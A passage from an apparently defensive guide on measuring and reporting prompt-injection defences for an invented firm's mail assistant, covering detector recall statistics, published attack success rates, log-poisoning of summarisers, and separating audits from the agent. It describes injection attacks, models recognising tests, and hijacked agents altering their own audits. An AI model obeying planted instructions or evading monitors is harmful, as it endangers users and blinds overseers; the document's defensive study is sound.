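The estimate of two missed attacks is imprecise. With 95 catches in 100 tests, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 89% to 98%, which corresponds to between 39 and 43 real attacks. Chance widens the range further, because a detector with a recall of exactly 95% would miss none of 40 attacks about one time in eight, and four or more about one time in seven. "A few" would describe the misses more fairly than "two".

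The larger problem is that real attacks may not resemble the tests. Suppose 80 of the firm's tests used well-known phrases and the detector caught 79 of them, while the other 20 were disguised as ordinary business requests and it caught 16. Recall would be 99% for the first group and 80% for the second. If every real attack that week was disguised as a business request, the estimate would rise from 40 to about 48. The report should therefore give the result for each type of test. Even then, the results cover only the types of attack the firm thought to test.

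Real attacks make better tests than invented ones. For a mail assistant, the public data from Abdelnabi and colleagues' contest are a good source, because contestants wrote their emails to get past the defences of a similar assistant. But a detector's developer may have trained it on the same data, and it would then do better on these tests than on new attacks. Attacks captured more recently avoid some of this problem. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes websites where the security company Zscaler found hidden text telling agents to make cryptocurrency payments. Zscaler tested an agent on the sites with 26 different models, and four of them made the payment. A firm can make such an attack harmless by replacing the attacker's account or address with one it controls.

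A developer that sees the tests can also improve its score on them without improving much on other attacks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes one way to check for this. In auto mode, a setting of Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier allows or blocks each tool call so the user doesn't have to approve it. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it again with attacks that Anthropic had not seen.

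The classifier now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Its miss rate over both sets fell from 12% to 7%. A firm should therefore keep some tests secret from whoever tunes its detector, and repeat its old tests after every update.

Anthropic warns readers not to treat 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weak points.

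### Comparing two detectors

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and putting them back, then checking how many fish in a second catch have marks. A firm can do something similar with two detectors.

Suppose the invented firm runs a second detector, from a different supplier, on the week's stored items. Reviewers confirm 20 injections among its flags. The input detector had also caught 19 of them, and the other one is the invitation. If these 20 are a fair sample of all the attacks, the input detector caught 19 out of 20, or 95%. The general formula is

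N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where N is the estimated number of attacks, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that each detector found, and m is the number that both found. Here it gives 38 × 20 / 19 = 40. The detectors found 39 different attacks between them, so about one is still missing.

The range is wider than it was for the seeded tests because it comes from 20 attacks instead of 100. Catching 19 out of 20 is consistent with a recall as low as 75%, which would mean about 51 attacks. But the 20 attacks are real, so the firm doesn't have to guess what attackers would write.

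The formula assumes that an attack missed by one detector is no more likely than any other to be missed by the second. Suppose the week also included 60 attacks of a kind that neither detector can catch. The three counts would still be 38, 20 and 19, and the estimate would still be 40, but the true number would be 100.

Shared blind spots like this are quite likely, because many detectors look for text that reads like a command. The Hacker News' *New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick* (2026) describes attacks that contain no command. They plant false information that the agent relies on, such as a forged sender name, so the agent does the user's own task wrongly. Two detectors that look for commands would probably both miss these attacks. Attackers may also target the detectors. In March 2026 the internet company Cloudflare found scripts with hidden instructions meant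 to mislead its AI-based detection systems (*Adversarial deception*, 2026). Text that misleads one language model may well mislead another, so a second detector is most useful if it works differently from the first.

The formula will also give too high a number if each detector specialises in a different kind of attack, because the detectors will catch few of the same attacks.

The firm can't use the action check's live results as the second detector's, although the check seems well suited to the role because it looks at what the agent does instead of what the text says. The input detector withheld 38 attacks before the model could read them, so the action check had no chance to catch them. The two controls therefore have no catches in common, and the formula would divide by zero. To compare them, the firm would have to feed the stored items to an isolated copy of the agent with the input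 detector switched off. Even then, the action check would find only the attacks that the model obeyed.

The seeded tests and the two detectors both give an estimate of 40, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both methods can miss the same unfamiliar attacks. The random sample covers every kind of attack that a reader can recognise, but it can't rule out a thousand missed attacks, so the report should include both the estimate and the sample result. For the invented week, the entry under "What is unknown" could read: "The input detector probably missed a few attacks of familiar kinds, including the calendar invitation. We can't reliably estimate how many unfamiliar attacks it missed. A random sample of 600 unflagged items contained no attacks, but there could still be up to about 1,000 among all the unflagged items."

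### Repeating attacks on a test copy

An attack that gets past the detector does harm only if the agent obeys it. To estimate how often the agent obeys, a firm can attack a copy of it that has an imitation mailbox and can't send anything outside. The share of these attacks that the copy obeys is the attack success rate.

Suppose 5 of 1,000 test attacks (0.5%) succeed. Even at this low rate, the agent may be unsafe, because an attacker can easily send another email. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

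| Attempts | Chance of at least one success at 0.5% per attempt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 15 | 7% |
| 50 | 22% |
| 200 | 63% |

Real attempts aren't fully independent. The same 0.5% could mean that one attack text in 200 always works and the others never do. An attacker who picked one text at random and sent it 200 times would then still have only a 0.5% chance of success.

Attackers who learn from their failures can do better than the table suggests. *AdapTools* (2026) describes an attack method that adapts its text to the agent and chooses less conspicuous tools, and reports a success rate 2.13 times as high. Longer conversations often help attackers too. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* describes tests of 15 models. Against GPT-5.4, 2.7% of single-prompt attacks succeeded, compared with 24.7% of attacks spread over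 several messages. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 3.6% and 16.2%.

Cisco's results can't be used to convert one kind of success rate into another. Cisco sent its prompts directly to the models instead of hiding them in content that an agent reads, and developers have since released newer models. Three of Amazon's models were also weaker against single prompts than against long conversations. A firm should measure the attack success rate on its own agent after 1, 15 and 200 attempts, and let the attacks change between attempts.

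The firm can also compare the test result with what happened during the week. If two attacks got past the input detector and each had a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that the agent would obey at least one was about 1%. Yet it obeyed the invitation and searched an employee's documents. This may have been bad luck, but it's more likely that the model obeys this kind of attack far more often than it obeyed the test attacks, or that many more than two attacks got through. At a 0.5% success rate, the firm should expect the model to obey about one in every 200 attacks it reads.

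The firm could give the test copy the invitation 50 times. If the agent obeys it 20 times, the 0.5% clearly doesn't apply to attacks like this one. If the agent never obeys it again, the possibility of many unseen attacks deserves more attention.

Test results can also make an agent look safer than it is because the model recognises the test. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes it harder to predict how they will behave in real use. An imitation mailbox should therefore contain a realistic amount of ordinary mail, rather than three messages from "Test User".

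### Published attack success rates

A firm that hasn't tested its own agent may look to the many published figures, which range from 0% to over 90% for recent products. Much of the difference comes from what the testers attacked, how often they tried, and which safeguards they left on.

Anthropic publishes prompt injection results in the system cards that accompany its models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports the figures for browser agents and for a general benchmark run by Gray Swan. For coding agents, the consulting agency Digital Applied (2026) took figures from the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a later model, states that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test reported.

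Gray Swan also compares models from different developers in its Frontier Hazard Tracker. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* report the tracker's recent results. The highest figure for coding products comes from IssueTrojanBench, a test by Singh, Yang and Chen described in Vaughan's *IssueTrojanBench and the Malicious Issue Attack Surface* (2026). The test gave three coding agents malicious versions of issues, the written requests that developers use to assign work on a project.

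| Target | Attempts | Attack success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser agent with safeguards | 129 scenarios | Claude Opus 5: 0% | The Decoder |
| Browser agent without safeguards | Number of attempts not given | Claude Opus 5: 3.7%; Claude Sonnet 5: 0.93% | The Decoder |
| Agents in general, Gray Swan's benchmark | 15 | Claude Opus 5: 2.0%; Mythos 5: 2.6%; Fable 5: 2.8%; Opus 4.8: 5.5% | The Decoder |
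| Agents in general, Gray Swan's tracker | 15 different attacks | Gemini 4 Argon: 2.3%; Gemini 4 Carbon: 2.5%; Nemotron 3.5 Super VL: 94.3% | UA.News |
| Same tracker | 15 different attacks | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 64.7% | Fakti.bg |
| Coding agent, attacks that adapt | 200 per scenario | Claude Fable 5: 0.41%; Opus 4.8: 2.09% | Digital Applied |
| Cursor, Claude Code and Codex Desktop, malicious issues | 4,176 runs in total | 66.5% overall | Vaughan |

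The two figures for coding agents, 0.41% and 66.5%, are compatible. In IssueTrojanBench, the hostile text is the agent's assigned task rather than material it consults along the way, so the agent has good reason to follow it. The higher figure is more relevant to a firm whose agent takes its tasks from tickets that strangers can write.

A success rate can be ambiguous even when the source gives the number of attempts. For example, "0.41%" beside "200 attempts per scenario" could mean that 0.41% of individual attempts succeeded, or that 0.41% of scenarios failed at some point during the 200 attempts. An attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts would be 56% under the first reading, if the attempts are independent, and 0.41% under the second. Anyone who quotes such a figure in a weekly report should check which rate it is.

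None of the rows describes a mail assistant at a 400-person firm, so the table is more useful for showing how much the risk can change with the model. On the same tracker, an attacker with 15 attacks has a 2.3% chance of succeeding against one model and a 94.3% chance against another. A firm that switches models therefore has to repeat its tests. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presents a method from a 14-model study that isolates one variable at a time and uses adaptive attacks. A firm can apply the same principle by changing only the model between two rounds of tests.

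### The auto mode test: no successes in 720 runs

A result of zero is the easiest to misread, and Anthropic has published a prominent one for Claude Code's auto mode. Besides using a classifier for tool calls, auto mode scans their results for hidden instructions. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test how well this resists indirect prompt injection.

Trajectory Labs prepared 72 scenarios and kept them secret from Anthropic. It ran each one 10 times in the versions of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex available on 17 July 2026. An attack succeeded if it led to an irreversible action that could harm the user, such as theft of sensitive data or financial fraud.

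| Product and setting | Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0% for each |
| Claude Code, no permission checks | Anthropic's latest models | 0.09% on average |
| Codex, automatic review | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% |
| Codex, full access | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% |

The percentages for Codex match 42 and 137 successes in 720 runs, so each combination of model and setting seems to have had 720 runs. If those runs were independent, the rule of three would put the true success rate in auto mode below 3/720, or about 0.4%.

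But 10 runs of the same scenario are not 10 separate pieces of evidence. A model that ignores a hidden instruction once will probably ignore it again. If every scenario always gives the same result, the test contains only 72 observations, and the upper limit is 3/72, or about 4%. For cases in between, statisticians use an effective sample size:

effective sample = 720 / (1 + 9ρ)

Here ρ measures how similar the runs of one scenario are, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). At ρ = 0.5, the effective sample is about 131 and the upper limit is about 2.3%. Because no attack succeeded, the test gives no way to estimate ρ for auto mode. A cautious reader should therefore use the 4% limit. Combining the results of the three Claude models doesn't lower the limit much, because they all faced the same 72 scenarios.

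*CodeIPI*, a smaller public test for coding agents from the UK's AI Security Institute, has 35 samples with an injection and 10 without. An agent that resisted all 35 injections could still have a true failure rate of about 8%. The institute reports no false positives in any run, but with only 10 harmless samples, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 26%.

The 4% limit also applies only to attacks like those in the test. Trajectory Labs had optimised them against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that isn't in the results. The attacks were therefore new to every model tested, which makes the comparison fair, but a real attacker can optimise against the model people are using now. Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI applications, summarises a 2026 paper that found that whether an attack carries over to another model depends strongly on the model. The test also used Trajectory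 Labs' own connection to the browser, so it left out any safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's browser extensions. OpenAI had released a new version of its automatic review shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the figures for Codex may already have been out of date.

The test is weak evidence about auto mode itself. Without any permission checks, attacks on the Claude models had an average success rate of 0.09%, which would be 2 successes in 2,160 runs if the average covers the same three models. Even if auto mode made no difference, there would be a one in four chance that both successes fell in the runs without it. Most of the resistance in this test came from the models. The browser results in the system card are better evidence for the safeguards, because the attack success rate against Opus 5 fell from 3.7% without them to 0% with them.

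Auto mode did less well in other tests that Anthropic reports in the same article. It missed 7% of Apollo's synthetic attacks after the improvements, and in a separate experiment it let through 116 of 1,053 dangerous commands (11%). These results show that the classifier can miss harmful actions that the model attempts, but they don't disprove Trajectory Labs' result of zero, because neither test measured prompt injection in the same way.

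Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes successful attacks on Opus 5 in auto mode, which the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported on 26 August 2026. The attacks succeeded in a small number of runs on a case outside the test set. This is compatible with 0 successes in 720 runs, because a sample of 72 scenarios can't put an upper limit on the success rate of kinds of attack it doesn't contain. A firm that quoted the result in its own report as "0% attack success" would mislead readers. A more accurate entry would be: "No attack succeeded in 72 scenarios, each run 10 times, with attacks optimised against an older model. The true success rate for similar attacks could be as high as 4%."

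## Producing the report automatically and keeping it trustworthy

A firm can automate most of its weekly report, but a language model should do only a small part of the work. The logs contain text that attackers wrote, so an attacker can hijack a model that reads them, just as they can hijack the agent.

### From the logs to the reader

*Invented example. Producing the report for 9–15 November on Monday 16 November*

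| Step | What happens | Use of a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | At 06:00 a separate server copies the week's log entries, settings and test results | None |
| Check completeness | Code compares the 5,820 traces with the 6,000 sessions started and looks for gaps in the entry numbers | None |
| Count | Code runs a saved query for each figure | None |
| Classify | Reviewers finish labelling the flagged items | May suggest labels |
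| Summarise | The server adds the opening sentences | May draft them from counts and labels |
| Sign | The server signs the report with a key that the agent can't reach | None |
| Deliver | The report reaches the risk owner by noon | None |

Some counting has to wait until the reviewers have finished, because the number of confirmed attempts depends on their labels.

The completeness check needs fixed code because a model may not notice what is absent. In *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents diagnose faults in cloud systems, the agents sometimes treated missing logs from a failed component as no evidence, although their absence was a sign of the fault. *Cloud-OpsBench* doesn't estimate how often this happened. If the check finds a gap, the server should still send the report and state the gap in its first line.

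Every figure should come from a query that a reviewer can rerun. The query behind the 838 blocks could count the entries from 9 to 15 November in which the input detector withheld an item, leaving out seeded tests. The server keeps the query, its version, its result and a frozen copy of the log entries it used. A reviewer who runs the query on that copy should get 838 again. If the result is 841, somebody has changed the data or the query. The copy is frozen because some entries arrive late. The next report should list those separately instead of changing an old total.

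A model can't provide this kind of check. Jing asked three models to judge the same proposed actions five times each, at the setting that should make their answers most repeatable. Depending on the model, all five answers agreed in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases. The test covered decisions about permissions rather than counts, but a reviewer can't rely on a figure that may change on the next run.

Fixed code can also contain mistakes. A bug in Jing's system caused errors on certain requests, and the program treated each error as a refusal, so the system looked stricter when part of it had stopped working. In a weekly report, a bug like this could appear as a rise in blocks. Before each report, the firm should run its queries on a small artificial log with known answers. A model can help write the queries, since a person can test them before anyone relies on the results.

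Models are more useful for suggesting labels, although their judgement can depend on how the log presents the evidence. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,551 judgements by five models that checked another model's work on 19 compliance tasks. The study varied only how detailed the record of the work was and how the evidence was labelled. More detailed records made some of the models reject more of the work, which caused more false alarms. Similarly, if a firm adds fields to its log, a model could label more events as attacks even if attackers' behaviour hasn't changed. The firm should compare the model's suggestions with human labels whenever the log format changes.

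### Attacks that reach the summariser through the logs

An attacker can put text in a log without having access to it, because the harness records an email's subject line and attachment names, which the sender chooses.

Eye Security's *Log Poisoning in OpenClaw* (2026) describes a flaw in how OpenClaw logged connections that failed early. OpenClaw recorded two values sent by the connecting party without filtering them, so anyone who could reach the system could submit almost 14,800 characters without logging in. The agent could then read that text, because users sometimes ask it to diagnose problems from its own logs. In Eye Security's test, the agent noticed the planted text and warned about it, and the researchers couldn't reliably make it follow the instructions. OpenClaw's developers have since fixed the flaw. GitLab's advisory notes that the danger arises when a model later reads the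 logs. That would include a model writing a report from them.

*LogJack* (Shah, April 2026) tested how often such attacks work. Eight models each acted as a debugging assistant that could read cloud logs and request commands, which the test software intercepted. Thirty-two of the log samples and related records contained a planted instruction, and ten harmless ones served as controls. Each model faced every attack five times under each of three prompts, for 160 trials per model per prompt. One prompt let the assistant investigate and fix problems, another told it to report its findings without fixing anything, and the third told it to carry out any fix it identified.

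Under the first prompt, models requested the attacker's exact command in anywhere from 0% of trials (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 86.2% (Llama 3.3 70B). When the prompt asked only for a report, four models never requested it and three did so in less than 2% of trials, but Llama still did so in 30%. A model that never requests the exact command can still be influenced by the log. Under the first prompt, Sonnet 4.6 requested some other dangerous command in 19.4% of trials, but it never did so with the harmless logs.

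Microsoft Azure's guardrail detected one of the 32 planted texts, Google Cloud's detected none, and Amazon's doesn't inspect tool results. The guardrails did detect the same texts without the surrounding log format, so a detector that works well on email may do badly on a log that quotes the email.

Shah wrote the attacks by hand and classified commands with unvalidated pattern rules. Developers have also released newer models since then, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. Using a summariser without tools is still justified whatever the exact percentages, because it can't run a planted command.

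### Protecting the summary

A summariser without tools can still write a misleading summary. Levine and colleagues at Datadog found the same risk in models that score stored conversations. Text in a conversation could influence the score, even though the model couldn't act on anyone's behalf.

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) measured how well simple defences work. They had GPT-4o mini summarise artificial security logs one entry at a time. In each test, 120 entries recorded an attack and also contained text meant to hide it. The table gives the share of summaries that left the attack out, played it down or followed the planted text.

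| Defence | Planted text imitates the log's own structure | Planted text claims authority |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 49% |
| Labelled fields and a warning that their content is untrusted | 75% | 44% |
| Labels, warning and a keyword filter | 27% | 35% |
| Labels, warning and a fixed set of outputs | 38% | 24% |

Most of the distorted summaries omitted the attack or played it down, and few called it harmless outright, so a program that searched for the word "harmless" would have missed nearly all of them. Pandey and Bhujang tested only one model, which is now old, and a weekly summary covers far more than one entry. Their results are still a good reason not to rely on a warning in the prompt.

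The safest design keeps the attacker's text away from the summariser. For the calendar invitation, the model would receive only fields with values from fixed lists, such as "source: outside invitation", "stage: action completed" and "blocked by: action check". Because a reader may still need to see what the attacker wrote, code can add a short excerpt after the model has finished, with a hash that identifies the full text in the restricted store. The code should escape the excerpt by replacing special characters, so that a link or image appears as plain text and can't load when someone opens the report. Escaping alone wouldn't protect a model, because the model could still read the words.

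The model that suggests labels has to read the hostile text. In Pandey and Bhujang's classification test, false claims of authority made an undefended model label 68% of attacks as harmless. The rate was 15% with labelled fields and a warning, but 33% when the model was also limited to a fixed set of outputs. A fixed list prevents a model from repeating the attacker's words, but the model can still choose the wrong entry. The labelling model's suggestions may change the order of reviewers' queue, but they should never remove an item from it.

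Fixed fields also help with the summariser's output. The firm could limit it to one sentence about the worst event and the numbers of the supporting log entries, and have code reject any answer with extra fields or an entry number that doesn't exist. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) uses a similar arrangement to diagnose software faults in autonomous heavy vehicles. Several models work from the same extracted log evidence, and code checks the format of their answers. The system's designers also hid the human reporter's suspected cause from all but one of the models, because earlier research had found that models rarely abandon an early theory or a hint. For the same reason, the firm shouldn't give the summariser last week's explanation.

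Code should then check the figures in the prose against the counts, or the model should write placeholders for the code to fill in. Either method guards against wrong numbers, but the prose can still link a correct number to the wrong thing. *LOOMSUM* (2026), a study of summaries of long reports with tables, describes outputs that linked valid figures to the wrong causes. In the invented report, the input detector blocked 38 injections, but a check that looked only for the number 38 would accept "The action check blocked 38 injections". The code should therefore check each number and its label together, and a person should check any claim about causes.

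### Who runs the audit

When an agent installs, runs and delivers its own audit, the audit can fail when the agent does. A hijacked agent could edit the audit script, and a crashed agent can't report the crash. SlowMist's nightly audit has this weakness because the agent sets it up. So does Prompt Security's watchdog, which uses OpenClaw's cron tool to schedule audits and its message tool to deliver them, according to skills.sh's *openclaw-audit-watchdog*.

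| Arrangement | The agent tries to alter the audit | The agent's machine stops | The agent's message account fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent runs and sends its own audit | Report at risk | No report | No report |
| Separate account, same machine, agent's channel | Safer, if the permissions hold | No report | No report |
| Separate machine, agent's channel | Audit out of reach, delivery at risk | Report arrives and shows the gap | No report |
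| Separate machine and channel | Audit and delivery out of reach | Report arrives and shows the gap | Report arrives |

The entries for a separate machine apply only if the agent cannot log in to that machine. The reporting server should fetch the data with its own account, which needs only read permission.

A separate account on the same machine protects the audit only if every path between the two accounts is closed. Jing kept the auditor, the rules and the log outside the area where the agent could write. Of 66 attacks that tested this boundary, one still deleted a decoy file on another drive, without an error message. With the protection switched off for comparison, two test attacks reached the live system through an administrative file share and deleted a protected file. Moving the audit to another machine removes most of these paths.

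A person who runs an agent at home may reasonably accept a self-run audit, which can still find careless settings. For an assistant that reads 400 people's mail, the cost of a small server is a weak reason not to run the audit separately.

Even a separate auditor depends on the harness for most of its data, but it can check that data against records from a system the agent doesn't control. For example, the auditor could compare the number of outside emails the harness logged with the number the mail server sent from the assistant's account. If the mail server's number is higher, some emails left through a route the harness didn't record.

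The signature lets anyone with the matching public key check that nobody has changed the report since the server produced it. The signed file should include the query versions, the fingerprint of the data and the latest hash from the chained log. Like the hash chain, the signature can't show that the figures are right, and it offers no protection if the agent or its administrator can use the signing key.

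### Missing reports and healthy checks

Someone who can't alter a report may still be able to stop it from arriving. A busy reader may not notice, or may assume there was little to report. A missing report must therefore raise an alarm, and the alarm must run on a different system from the one that produces the report.

At the invented firm, a monitor could check at noon on Monday that the report has reached the risk owner's mailbox, because the mail filter may quarantine a message that quotes attacks even after the server has sent it. The monitor should also verify the signature, the dates and that all eleven parts are present, or last week's report could pass. If anything is wrong, it calls the security lead. The firm should hold back a report on purpose a few times a year to test the alarm.

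The same reasoning applies to individual checks, so the report should list those with healthy results too, as SlowMist's audit does. It should mark each check as "healthy", "problem" or "did not run". For healthy results, it should also include what the check examined, such as "12 standing approvals checked, none expired". The full list can go in an appendix, and the first page can show how many checks ran.

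Reporting healthy results explicitly may also prevent false alarms. *Causely* (2026), a vendor's paper about its own product, describes an agent that reported an incident when there was no fault. The paper attributes the error to raw data that didn't clearly show that nothing was wrong. The vendor has an interest in this explanation because its product supplies the missing information, but adding a healthy result takes almost no effort.

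### Errors in model-written summaries

*LLM4Log* (2026), a review of research on log analysis, ranks summarisation among the log tasks best suited to language models. It adds that a summary is useful only if it stays faithful to concrete evidence, and recent tests show that models' summaries often do not.

*SLS-Bench* (Iakovlev, Spanring and Flechl, 2026) contains 90 tests based on public reports of real computer failures. In each test, 14 models had to work out what happened from an artificial log, averaging about 56,000 lines, and write a summary. Two other models scored the summaries from 0 to 1 against reference answers, with 0.75 meaning a good match. GPT-5.4 scored highest at 0.73, and the weakest model scored 0.06. The best models usually identified the general course of the failure, but did less well on the timeline and on supporting their claims with log entries. In its most poorly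 supported summaries, GPT-5.4 mostly omitted or misread important evidence.

These tests are harder than the task proposed here, because the models had to find the evidence themselves. Across ten of the runs, ordinary code could have computed beforehand about a fifth of the results that GPT-5.4 got from its analysis tools. This supports having code do the counting before a model writes the summary. Newer models may also score higher. At its medium setting, GPT-5.4 needed about seven minutes and $1.56 per summary, which is practical for a weekly report.

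Invented details are harder to notice than omissions because they often sound plausible. In an example from *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a model correctly named file uploads as the affected service but blamed a general fault in the servers or database. The real cause was a change to the settings of a load balancer, which distributes traffic between servers. Automatic scores based on word overlap still rated the answer highly, so a firm should not use them to judge its summaries.

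The problem also occurs outside computer logs. *Faithful by Design* (2026), a study of model-written summaries of clinical trials, found that unsupported claims were the main fault in a sample of 51. Their average score was 1.55 on a scale from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (full faithfulness).

An invented permission would be an especially serious error in an agent's security report. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) examined summaries that agents wrote when their sessions became too long. For two open-weight models, 0.1% and 1.3% of the summaries described an authorisation that the record didn't support. If a model with the higher rate summarised all 5,820 of the fictional firm's logged sessions, about 76 summaries would contain such an authorisation. The entry on approvals should therefore come directly from the log.

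A model may also identify the right event but misstate its severity, for example by calling the invitation a "blocked attempt" and leaving out the document search. Code should assign severity using a written rule, such as "any action completed for an attacker is at least high severity".

The invented firm has only seven campaigns in the week and may not need a model to write the summary. Code could fill in a template, and the security lead could write the opening sentences in a few minutes. A model saves more time at a firm with hundreds of incidents, where people are also less likely to notice its errors.

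### Measuring the errors on a sample

One weekly summary is too small a sample to measure accuracy. If the model also writes a short summary of each campaign, the invented firm would have about 50 after seven weeks. An analyst could check them as follows:

1. Before reading a summary, list the facts from the log that it must contain, such as the furthest stage the attack reached and the control that stopped it.
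2. Count the required facts that are missing. Omission rate = missing facts / required facts.
3. Look for a log entry that supports each claim. Unsupported rate = unsupported claims / all claims.
4. Compare the severity with the written rule, and record ratings that are too low separately from those that are too high.

Suppose the 50 summaries should contain 300 facts and 24 are missing, an omission rate of 8%. The firm should check which facts are missing, because omitting a time matters much less than omitting a document search. If four of the 50 summaries rate the severity too low, the sample rate is also 8%, but the true rate could be from about 2% to 19%. If no summary in the sample contains an invented detail, the true rate of summaries with invented details could still be up to 6%, by the rule of three.

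Reports are worth scoring on more than accuracy. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (Okada, Oba and Yanai, 2026) presents a checklist for security reports, developed from 13 published guidelines and interviews with 15 practitioners. Besides accuracy, the checklist covers whether the main conclusion is clear, whether the proposed actions are specific and prioritized, and whether the level of detail suits the reader.

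A second model can help with the scoring if the firm tests it first. Iakovlev and colleagues tested their two judges on summaries of known quality, and the judges put 90% and 62% of them in the right category. The firm could run a similar test by changing a few facts in correct summaries and counting how many changes the judge catches. The test should also include campaigns whose text tries to influence a model, because a judge that reads the original logs is open to the same attacks as the summariser. The firm should repeat the whole exercise whenever it changes the model or the prompt.

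## How a person should review the report

The invented firm's report arrives at noon on Monday 16 November, and the first decision is due by Wednesday. Before the risk owner decides anything, the security lead has to check the figures against the logs and find out what the worst event involved. The analyst who labelled the week's flags helps with this.

### The order of the review

The security lead reviews coverage and changes first because every other figure depends on them. She compares the 97% coverage with earlier weeks and looks for anything the 180 unlogged sessions have in common, such as a department or a tool. She then checks whether anyone has repeated the security tests since the file converter's packages changed, and reruns the queries behind one or two figures on the frozen copy of the log.

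She reviews completed actions next, because most of the harm would be there. She opens the trace of the session with the calendar invitation and reads the invitation, the search terms, the documents returned and the refused email to see whether anything from those documents went elsewhere, such as into the assistant's memory or a web request. Meanwhile, the analyst compares each of the 231 approved outside emails with the request that led to it.

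For the confirmed attempts, the reviewer asks how close each of the seven campaigns came to succeeding. The detector withheld all 20 copies of the fake newsletter. But if it scored them at 0.82, just above its threshold of 0.80, a small change in wording might get the next copy through.

In the fourth step, the analyst reads raw material chosen at random, consisting of the 600 unflagged items and 20 whole sessions. Detectors will not have flagged most of these sessions. Whole sessions can reveal an agent doing something the user never asked for, even when none of the text looks hostile. The analyst should judge each one before looking at the detectors' verdicts.

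The reviewer reads the unknowns last because by then she can tell which findings they affect, such as the claim that no data left the firm.

The reviewer should then record a decision for each finding: fix it, accept the risk, investigate further, or dismiss it as a false alarm. The record should include the reviewer's name, the date, the evidence they looked at and their reason. Dismissals need reasons too, so that people can learn from the wrong ones. An invented entry for the invitation could read: "The search returned 14 documents, including two contracts. The mail server has no outgoing message. Investigate further: check the assistant's memory by Tuesday. Security lead, 16 November."

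### What the reviewer needs

The reviewer needs read-only access to the chained log, the agent's settings and the mail server's records, and to the stored text when she states a reason for reading it. She shouldn't review her own work, so the person who tunes the detector can explain its misses but can't sign off on them. Nobody should paste a suspicious email into their own AI assistant to ask what it means.

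*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a reviewer's knowledge of the work matters more than familiarity with AI tools. In the study, 36 people used a coding agent to write short Python functions. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden fault that passed the supplied checks. Beginners in Python found and fixed 16.7% of these faults, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The percentages are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern is plausible. Similarly, a person reviewing a mail assistant needs to know what an ordinary request from the purchasing department looks like. A security analyst may not know this, in which case someone from the department should read the assistant's traces too.

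### The time budget

Reading 838 flags at two minutes each takes about 28 hours. The software can shorten this by grouping flags with nearly the same text. Suppose it finds 190 groups, 150 of which contain only one flag. The analyst reads one flag from each group in full, which takes 380 minutes. For the other 648 flags, the screen shows only the words that differ from the one read in full, and the analyst spends ten seconds on each. That takes another 108 minutes, for a total of about 8 hours.

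*Invented example. Time for one weekly review*

| Task | Amount | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage, changes and detector faults | | 20 min |
| Session with the invitation | 1 trace | 45 min |
| Approved outside mail | 231 at 1 minute | 3 h 51 min |
| Flags | 190 groups | 8 h 8 min |
| Campaigns | 7 at 5 minutes | 35 min |
| Unflagged items | 600 at 20 seconds | 3 h 20 min |
| Whole sessions | 20 at 6 minutes | 2 h |
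| Unknowns and decisions | | 45 min |
| Total | | 19 h 44 min |

Grouping cuts the review from nearly 40 hours, a full-time job, to a little over a day each for two people.

Giving every item in a group the label of the first would also save the extra 108 minutes, but an attacker could exploit this by copying a harmless newsletter that the detector often flags and changing one line. People may also turn a "harmless" label into a permanent rule that the detector should ignore similar text. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that such exclusions accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules, so each one should have an expiry date.

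Ranking the groups saves more time, but it can also cause the reviewer to miss more attacks. The firm could put groups containing requests for the agent to pay, send or delete something at the top, then read the first 60 and a random 13 of the remaining 130. That would save roughly half of the eight hours. But a hostile group among the 130 would have a 90% chance of going unread that week. If the same attacker came back every week, there would still be a 35% chance after ten weeks that nobody had read any of the attempts.

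The ranking can also be wrong. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) points out that tools which rank alerts by statistics, such as how rare an event is, do poorly against attackers who use a system's ordinary commands. The assistant's document search was an ordinary command. The Hacker News (2026) argues that if nobody investigates low-ranked alerts, nobody finds the misses or corrects the ranking. The random 13 are included so that the reviewer can find such misses and correct the ranking.

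If the reviewers run short of time, they should cut their review of the flagged items before anything else in the table. The detector had already withheld those 838 items, so labeling them late delays any legitimate mail among them and makes the count of attempts less exact. Any attack that got through would be among the approved mails, the unflagged items and the whole sessions.

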